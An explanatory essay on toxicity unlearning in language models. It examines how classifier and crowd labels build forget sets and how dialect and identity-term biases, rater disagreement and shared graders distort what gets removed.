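# What Toxicity Unlearning Removes When a Classifier Supplies the Labels

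## How toxicity labels reach a language model

Toxicity unlearning is the attempt to remove abusive language that a language model learned from its training text. Developers have to supply examples of what to remove, and they usually select them by label. The labels come either from crowd workers who marked comments as "toxic" or from a classifier trained on those workers' votes. Some labels are wrong, and errors are more common in text by and about minority groups. An unlearning method uses the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

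### From a comment to a forget set

Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man", which is not abusive. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, roughly half of the comments containing the word must have been labelled toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. This could have happened even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly.

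Raters also make mistakes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their votes, includes the real comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four in five raters in the control group called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Outsiders found similar errors in Jigsaw's public tool. Fortune (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity. A harmless comment by a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*.

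A developer who needs toxic examples can take every comment that a classifier scores above some cut-off. Jigsaw's slides, hosted by Data Council, show that a naively trained classifier gave 0.82 to "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.52 to "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation". A cut-off of 0.5 collects both sentences, and a cut-off of 0.8 collects only the first. The collected comments become the forget set, and the unlearning method then makes the model less likely to write them. The example of "I am a gay man" going through these steps is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary practice.

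### What the terms mean

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive others out of the conversation. The instructions given to raters require only one of these two conditions, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's tool. An insult that everyone in the thread enjoys therefore counts as toxic under the raters' instructions, even though it doesn't meet the published definition.

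A **toxicity classifier** gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, as Hartmann and colleagues note, but real comment sections contain far less toxic text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) found 8% of 1.8 million comments toxic. If the calibration holds at an even split, Bayes' rule implies that on a site with that rate, a comment scored 0.7 has about a 17% chance of being toxic, and one scored 0.9 about 44%. Most users of Perspective set their cut-off between those two scores, Jigsaw said in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) read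 the scores directly as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them.

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a strict definition of **unlearning** in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The training data is split into a **forget set** and a **retain set**, and the unlearned model should behave like a model trained on the retain set alone. If 900 of 10,000 training comments are toxic, the target is the behavior of a model trained on the other 9,100. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model to check this, so in practice the goal is the vaguer one of removing the forget set's content and keeping everything else. The goal is vaguer still in toxicity work, because the forget set is often a public collection that stands in for the abusive text the model was actually trained on. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reveal and Release* that such a collection can miss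 part of what the model has learned and include material unrelated to the target.

The labels determine which texts go in the forget set and which go in the retain set. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts a Wikipedia comment in the forget set if any of six toxicity labels is positive, and in the retain set otherwise. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) splits the retain set in two. When the forget set holds toxic sentences about LGBTQ groups, harmless sentences about the same groups form the adjacent retain set, and all remaining sentences form the remote retain set. If labeled correctly, "I am a gay man" belongs in the adjacent retain set.

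**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely tokens. After a successful unlearning run, perplexity should rise on the toxic text and stay put on the rest.

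### The main collections

- Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments: about 159,000 comments with human labels for toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.
- Civil Comments: the 1.8 million forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released with crowd workers' toxicity ratings. Among comments that mention homosexuality, 28% are toxic.
- RealToxicityPrompts: about 100,000 half-sentences from web pages, which Gehman and colleagues sampled by Perspective score. A prompt counts as toxic above 0.5, and no human voted on it.
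- ToxiGen: toxic and harmless sentences about minority groups, written by a language model.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity stands behind all but ToxiGen, either through the instructions to the raters or through the classifier.

### Four places where labels enter

Toxicity labels most obviously reach a language model through the forget set. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses comments from the Civil Comments dataset with a toxicity score above 0.8. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses the toxic half of ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites.

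Developers also use toxicity labels before training a model, when they score their training text and drop what the classifier flags. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that use Perspective for this filtering, and they name Google and DeepMind among the developers who report doing so. The model can't learn from any harmless sentences that the filter drops.

Developers also use the labels to train or steer small components. One such component is a probe, a simple classifier that works on a language model's internal activations. Mohanty and colleagues train a small network of this kind to tell forget-set comments from retain-set comments. Its output estimates how much more likely a comment is among the toxic texts than among the others, and they use that estimate to rank which comments to remove first. A toxicity score can also serve as a reward. Xie and colleagues search for instructions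 that get a model to write toxic text, and they reward each instruction for the toxicity and variety of the text it produces. The toxicity scorer therefore influences which examples are generated, as well as sorting them. The procedure produced 89,497 samples, which became the forget set.

Labels enter for the last time when the model is evaluated. The usual test gives the model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, samples 25 continuations of each and scores them with Perspective. Xie and colleagues report that the worst score per prompt, averaged over the hardest prompts, fell from 0.73 to 0.30, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 7.2 to 7.6. Mohanty and colleagues' perplexity test also depends on labels, because it measures perplexity on toxic and safe test comments that are separated using the same six labels. If a harmless comment in the test set is mislabeled as toxic, the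 model gets credit for predicting it worse.

### One tool as labeller and grader

Using the same classifier, or several trained on the same labels, in more than one of these places can hide labeling errors. Suppose two models each write 1,000 continuations, and 20 from each are abusive. One model also writes 30 harmless sentences about gay life that the classifier wrongly flags, while the other has lost the ability to write such sentences. The classifier reports 5% toxic output for the first model and 2% for the second, so the second scores better even though both produce the same amount of abuse. The classifier can also miss hateful text when filtering, then miss the model's imitations of that text when testing.

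Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop across the literature on Perspective. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 83 use the tool as a baseline, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 for social science and 29 to filter training data; the other 18 are critiques. They conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity narrowed to one system's decision threshold, and that evaluating models with the tool confirms the errors introduced by filtering with it.

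Ilharco and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, although Perspective played no direct part in it. They trained GPT-2 Large on Civil Comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They graded 1,000 generated texts with Detoxify, an open classifier. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. But Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, one of which used about two million Civil Comments. The labels used to select the forget set were therefore also used to train the classifier that graded the result. If the model had become worse at ordinary talk about gay people, this would not necessarily have been visible in either the toxicity rate or the perplexity.

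It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hartmann and colleagues say that the case for the loop in their position paper rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search, and they did not measure how large its effect is. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs, so a large fall in the score probably does reflect a fall in abuse. But a hundred texts of each kind are too few to tell whether the disagreements are concentrated in sentences about one group.

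Using a different classifier for grading helps somewhat. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* scores its outputs with a separate classifier, TRuST, but its test prompts still come from RealToxicityPrompts, where Perspective scores guided the selection. Other papers still grade with Perspective. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to grade seven models and cites its credibility in academic research. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to grade a detoxified GPT-2 but warns that it may flag African American English as toxic. Xie and colleagues argue that using a scorer to build forget data is justified because evaluation needs one anyway. Evaluation does need a scorer, but that is a reason to use two scorers with separate training data.

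### Perspective's closure

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can rerun unlearning evaluations that used it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with migration and mentions only "various tools available" that Perspective inspired. Reruns were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these for comparisons on the saved texts, but not to score what a new model writes.

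No single successor has taken over. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend general language models to their users, and researchers increasingly use such models for labelling too. Detoxify is free and open but still relies on Jigsaw's labels, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight safety classifiers, take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier has both a stated definition of what it measures and measurements that others can repeat.

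### Three meanings of "removed"

Some methods use toxicity labels to remove text from a dataset. Filtering does this, as does the ranking method of Mohanty and colleagues, who stress that they select data and do not edit the model. A model trained afterwards never sees the removed text, but it may learn the same things from the text that remains.

A stronger claim is that unlearning removes a capability from the model, so that the model fails even when asked to use it. Xie and colleagues came closer to testing this with programming than with toxicity. After unlearning, their model solved 0.3% of a set of coding problems, down from 69%. Its score on school mathematics, which they had tried to protect, dropped from 74% to 65%.

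A model may also stop producing toxic text while keeping the capability to produce it. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 as it writes. PPLM doesn't change the model's weights, so turning off the steering restores the original behavior. Yet on toxic prompts, PPLM cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 88% to 49%, while further training on non-toxic text cut it only to 59%. (PPLM's figure is based on 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which makes it lower.) We therefore can't tell from a low toxicity score whether a model has lost a capability or is only suppressing it. The difference matters for harmless text as well. A blocklist containing "gay" would stop a model from writing "I am a gay man" without changing what it had learned about gay people. Filtering such sentences out of the training text would leave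 the model free to use the word, but it would know less about how gay people use it themselves.

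## Checking the labels for dialect and identity words

Classifiers label harmless texts as toxic for two main reasons. In **sampling bias**, a group's name appears mostly in abusive texts in the training data because people abuse the group online. Jigsaw's early classifiers scored "I am a gay man" as toxic for this reason, which can happen even when annotators make no mistakes. In **annotation bias**, an annotator who doesn't speak a dialect wrongly labels an ordinary sentence in it as rude, and the classifier learns the mistake.

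Sampling bias and annotation bias affect a forget set differently. If the developer takes comments straight from human labels, sampling bias alone puts no harmless sentences in the forget set, though it leaves few harmless sentences about the group in the retain set. If a classifier picks the comments, sampling bias puts harmless sentences in the forget set as well. Annotation bias does so in both cases, and having the same annotators label more comments only adds more of the same mistakes.

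### Identity words

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and counted how often they occur in toxic Wikipedia comments and in all comments. These counts also give the share of comments with a given term that are toxic, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{P(\text{term} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{term})}$$

The last column of the table applies this with $P(\text{toxic}) = 9.6\%$, the rate in their test set. The counts are rounded, so the results are approximate.

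| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

"Black" and "white" are barely skewed, probably because they are also colour names. A low figure for "black" is therefore weak evidence about comments on Black people.

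To measure the effect on a classifier, Dixon and colleagues put the terms into fixed sentence templates. Some were harmless ("I am a ⟨term⟩ person, ask me anything") and some were toxic ("I hate all ⟨term⟩"). This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference between two terms comes from the terms. They summed up the differences as

$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|,$$

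where FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is that rate for sentences with term $t$.

To fix this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. The sum of differences fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding 4,620 random passages left it slightly higher, at 77.7. The classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments.

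Adding less than 4% to the training data removed slightly more than a quarter of the problem. Encyclopedia articles contain few first-person sentences like "I am a gay man", which may be one reason the added data didn't remove more.

### Dialect

Perspective once scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African American English (AAE), the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers don't hear the second as rude. Sap, Card and colleagues reported this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and looked for the same pattern in two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One holds 24,783 tweets found with terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. The other, by Founta and colleagues, holds about 100,000.

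Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the Hatebase tweets (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta tweets (r = 0.35). It hardly correlated with "hate speech" in the Hatebase tweets (r = −0.06), so the problem in that dataset was with the milder label, "offensive".

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The Hatebase classifier flagged 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of harmless tweets in standard English. The Founta classifier flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. Annotators had labeled these tweets harmless, so the classifiers added these errors to any the annotators had made. The Hatebase classifier also passed 7.9% of toxic tweets in standard English as harmless, against 1.1% in AAE. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers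 gave AAE about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive.

These figures don't show that annotators misread the dialect, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of annotators. A control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. In the control group, 42.5% of answers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, 26.9% of the control group said yes, compared with 18.0% of the race group. Knowing the likely dialect made no statistically significant difference to the answers to this second question.

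The instructions also told the two informed groups that some words are harmless in AAE, so part of the effect may be compliance. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the label for the same tweet changed with what the annotator knew about its author, and the usual labelling task gives annotators only the text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) also cites later work in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated AAE as more toxic.

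Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that the pattern extends beyond the two collections above. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets: those two, two on racism and sexism by Waseem (one with Hovy), and one on harassment by Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran each classifier on tweets by people who mostly write in AAE and by people who mostly write in standard English.

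| Training collection | Label | AAE tweets flagged | Standard English tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Hatebase | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

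The pattern reversed only for the "racism" label in Waseem and Hovy's set, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of AAE tweets and 0.3% of the others. The gap is no smaller for the Waseem tweets, which feminist and anti-racism activists labelled, so political expertise doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the dialect.

Sampling bias affects dialect as well. Davidson and colleagues point out that AAE is over-represented in the Hatebase tweets because some of Hatebase's terms are common in AAE. A developer who searches for toxic text by keyword will collect a lot of AAE before anyone labels the text.

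In a newer test, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) used toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, to score 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times as toxic. For "identity hate" the averages were 0.046 and 0.005, or 8.8 times. Both of these averages are far below any usual cut-off, so the larger ratio is less alarming than it looks. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled the average up. Toxic-bert flagged a larger share of AAE tweets than of standard English tweets at every cut-off except the extremes, which is more useful to know for a forget set than the averages are. But Ghimire counted all 20,000 tweets as harmless, and some of the flagged ones were probably toxic.

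### Inferred dialect and different content

All these comparisons rely on a model to decide which tweets are in AAE, and nearly all use the one from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They collected 59.2 million tweets with a location and looked up the racial make-up of the census block group each came from, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. Their model learned which words are typical of which neighbourhoods. It estimates what share of a tweet's language is typical of Black neighbourhoods, and most researchers count a tweet or a user as AAE if that share is above 80%.

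Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the language that the model linked to Black neighbourhoods as in the rest. The habitual "be" ("I be tripping") was 12 times as common in the AAE tweets as in the white-aligned ones. The model detects the dialect, but it is a rough guide to a writer's race, since many Black Americans don't write in AAE and some other people do.

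A more serious problem is that a swear word can raise both a tweet's AAE score and its toxicity score, because the dialect model works from words and the spellings it links to Black neighbourhoods include "bxtch". Sap and colleagues avoided using the dialect model by analysing 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were still 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive. That is less than the twofold gap for inferred dialect, as one would expect if many of those tweets were in standard English.

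Using stated race doesn't address the other half of the objection, that tweets in the two varieties may differ in content. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both. Davidson and colleagues tried to control for content by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur that ends in "-a", the ratio for "offensive" fell from 2.7 to 1.2, and the ratio for "hate speech" from 2.6 to 0.9. That word is 15 times as common in the AAE tweets, so it explains a good part of the overall gap. But among tweets with "b*tch", the Founta classifier's ratio for "hateful" rose from 1.8 to 2.7.

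Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words and replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning. A classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets labeled 96% of the originals offensive and 64% of the edited versions. In a hand check of 50 edited tweets, 78% had no swear words left and kept their meaning, so leftover swearing accounts for some of the 64%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the drop, but found that its size depends heavily on the replacement words. Harris and colleagues also found that tweets with typical AAE grammar were flagged about as often as AAE tweets in general. They didn't compare these tweets with the same sentences in standard grammar, so the result doesn't rule out grammar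 as a cause.

The choice of texts also changes the size of the gap. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity score correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in two labelled collections, but at 0.06 in a random sample of general tweets. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The gap also appears outside tweets collected by keyword. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) also used two collections of spoken interviews, where heavy users of AAE got higher toxicity scores even when they talked about nearly the same subject as other speakers.

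The objection is therefore partly right. Some of the twofold gap comes from how often people use certain words, though we can't tell how much from the tweet comparisons. The problem for unlearning remains, because if AAE speakers use a word without hostility and the classifier flags it, those harmless uses still go into the forget set.

### What matched pairs settle

A matched pair is one message written in two dialects, or one sentence with two group names. If the meaning is the same and the labels differ, the wording caused the difference. With matched pairs, researchers don't have to infer the author's dialect or assume that two sets of tweets are equally toxic. In Ghimire's example, toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" at 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.8, only the "Muslim" version goes into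 the forget set.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), the largest recent audit of this kind, tests filters that screen text prompts for image generators. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in five dialects of English. NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE, 43.8% in Chicano English, 15.7% in Indian English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. A filter can thus flag one dialect more often than standard English but not another, so a test on AAE doesn't cover the other dialects.

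Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until, by a similarity measure, the prompts had changed as much as they had in the AAE version. The typos changed the false-positive rate by 0.03 points, compared with 16.8 points for AAE.

They then retrained the same kind of filter on standard English alone. On average, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 points, and this gap nearly disappeared when dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data. Each rewritten prompt had kept the label of its original, so the gap did not come from annotators misreading dialect. A dialect gap can therefore arise simply because the training data contains none of the dialect.

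The usefulness of matched pairs depends on how closely the two versions match. On the similarity measure, where 1 means identical, a harmless AAE rewrite scored 0.69 against its original, and two different harmless prompts from the same category scored 0.56. One rewrite turned a "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the filter's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92, which the new word "sick" may have contributed to. No native speakers checked the rewrites. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces a better source of pairs, REAL-AAE, which adds standard versions to sentences that AAE speakers wrote and has native speakers validate them.

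Developers who use a language model as labeller need the same test. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, 2024) used rules to rewrite ToxiGen sentences in ten English dialects and had three small language models rate them. Accuracy on the dialects differed from accuracy on standard English by only two to four points. This is limited reassurance, because the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time across all the languages tested, and equal accuracy can hide a shift in the errors. A model that flags 20 more harmless sentences in a dialect and misses 20 fewer toxic ones has the same accuracy as before.

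Pairs don't show how common the affected wording is in the text a developer plans to search. They also don't show whether the gap came from the annotators or from the choice of training data.

### The check

The check belongs before the developer builds the forget set, and it has to use the same labeller and cut-off as the real run. It needs four kinds of text:

- About 1,000 harmless matched pairs in AAE and standard English, which AAE speakers have confirmed to be harmless and equal in meaning. Other dialects that are common in the data need their own pairs.
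- Harmless sentences with identity terms, both from templates and from real comments by members of the groups.
- Toxic versions of both, to measure what the labeller misses.
- Harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues report that four classifiers got only 18% to 40% of such sentences right in a test suite called HateCheck, though they handled ordinary harmless swearing almost perfectly.

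If the labels come from people, the developer can mix the pairs into the annotators' normal queue, so that no annotator sees both versions of a sentence.

For the dialect pairs, the rate to compare is the false-positive rate in each variety. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the labeller flags only the AAE version, $c$ the number in which it flags only the standard version, and $n$ the number of pairs. The difference between the two rates and its approximate 95% interval are

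$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad d \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a labeller flags both versions in 30 of 1,000 pairs, only the AAE version in 60 and only the standard version in 20. The false-positive rate is 9% for the AAE versions and 5% for the standard versions, a difference of 4 points with an interval from 2.3 to 5.7.

None of these studies sets a tolerance, so the developer has to choose one before scoring anything. Two percentage points is a reasonable default. Random typos moved the false-positive rates of two of the three text filters that Kim and colleagues tested by less than half a point, so odd spelling alone is unlikely to produce a two-point gap. A gap that size is also large enough to matter, because it would send an extra 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless AAE comments to the forget set.

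If the whole interval lies above two points, as in the example, the work should stop until the developer has changed the labeller or corrected the labels, for instance by having AAE speakers relabel them. If the whole interval lies below two points, the work can continue. If the interval includes two points, the developer needs more pairs. A limit in points is too lenient for a labeller that rarely flags anything, so the work should also stop if the false-positive rate in AAE is clearly more than double the standard rate.

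A check is most likely to pass by accident when the sample is small. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, the interval in the example would be more than three times as wide. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), one comparison with a strict dialect cut-off had 70 AAE tweets against 13,376 in standard English. The same paper reports a false-positive rate of zero for AAE in the Hatebase tweets, where Sap and colleagues had measured 46.3%. The way researchers assign dialect also affects the sample. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) assigns each tweet its most probable dialect in some experiments, which keeps more tweets but makes the groups less distinct.

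For identity terms, the developer should compare each term's false-positive rate with the rate over all terms and apply the same limit to the worst term. The average over 51 terms can be low even when the rate for "queer" is high. With that many terms, one may exceed the limit by chance, so the developer should test any failing term again on new sentences. Because sentences from one template are nearly identical, the developer has to calculate the interval by resampling whole templates, as Sabadin and colleagues do.

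The developer should also compare the miss rates, the shares of toxic texts that the labeller marks as non-toxic, and apply the same limit to them. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service showed no rise in false positives for AAE, but it caught 26.9% of the harmful prompts in AAE, compared with 30.0% in standard English. A labeller with that fault would put a larger share of abusive AAE texts than of abusive standard English texts in the retain set, and the unlearning method would preserve what the model learned from them.

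## Checking disagreement, thresholds and the choice of labeller

A test for dialect and identity errors uses a fixed labeller and cut-off. The developer chooses both, and a different choice can halve or triple the size of the forget set drawn from the same text.

### From votes to a label

Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it answered. They chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic answers, so "hard to say" counts the same as "not toxic". In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) treat a comment as toxic if its score is at least one half. Of the 1.25 million comments from reply threads that they studied, 66% have four raters. For those comments, the score can take only five values, and two toxic ratings are enough to make the comment toxic.

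If one of four raters calls a comment toxic, the comment scores 0.25 and belongs in the retain set. If a second rater had ticked "toxic" instead of "hard to say", it would score 0.5 and go into the forget set.

Swapping one rater for another can have the same effect. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, four of the five control raters but no LGBTQ raters called the comment about fear for gay family members toxic. If two of those four control raters and two LGBTQ raters label the comment, it scores 0.5 and goes into the forget set. Replacing one of the two control raters with a third LGBTQ rater lowers the score to 0.25, and the comment stays out.

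Chance plays a large part with so few votes. If a share $p$ of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and four of them vote independently, then

$$P(\text{at least 2 of 4}) = 1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3, \qquad P(\text{all 4}) = p^4.$$

| Raters who would call the comment toxic | Chance that at least two of four do | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.2% |
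| 30% | 35% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 52% | 3% |
| 60% | 82% | 13% |
| 80% | 97% | 41% |

Because ties count as toxic, a comment that only 40% of raters object to is slightly more likely than not to get the label.

### Who votes, and what they see

People's votes also depend on their beliefs, so their errors, unlike random ones, may fall more heavily on some groups. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured the link between beliefs and ratings in two online studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts had anti-Black content, five were in AAE and five contained swear words, with no overlap. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post got ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. In this study, the posts in AAE or with anti-Black content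 could also contain swear words or slurs.

Participants also answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions on racist beliefs came from the Modern Racism Scale, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The others measured support for a right to offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, belief in one correct English, empathy and altruism. The table gives the main correlations between these attitudes and ratings of racism among the 641 participants.

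| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters on the anti-Black posts, and less than 1% on the AAE posts. No attitude correlated significantly with how *offensive* people found the AAE posts, and Black and white raters did not differ reliably. The paper's abstract mentions the anti-Black and AAE results together, but only the anti-Black one is large.

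The 571-post study showed somewhat clearer differences over AAE. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). On posts with the reclaimed slur that ends in "-a", the coefficient for racism was 0.47. This fits the evidence that particular words cause part of the dialect gap. It also suggests that recruiting Black raters would not by itself correct the labels on AAE, and that a rater's knowledge of the dialect should be tested separately. The larger risk from raters' beliefs is that people who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts will put them in the retain set.

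A classifier may pick up the same leanings. In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for raters low in them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Whether raters belonged to the group under discussion made more difference in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,822 posts consist of 2,520 ToxiGen posts about eight groups, plus versions of them set in a machine-written conversation. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Members' and outsiders' labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ones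 to posts about Asian people. A developer who relied on outsiders' labels would therefore tend to put harmless sentences about Black people in the forget set and leave insults to Asian people in the retain set.

Some of the 27.5% is noise, since two trios from the same group would sometimes disagree too. Agreement among all raters was low, between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the differences in direction are statistically significant.

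A mixed panel of raters may fix most of this. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same small language model on three sets of labels and tested it against group members' labels on 669 posts. Its accuracy was 75.2% when trained on members' labels, 74.9% when trained on the majority label from all six raters, and 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels. Perspective's accuracy was 58.6%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a classifier that labelled every post harmless would have done about as well as Perspective.

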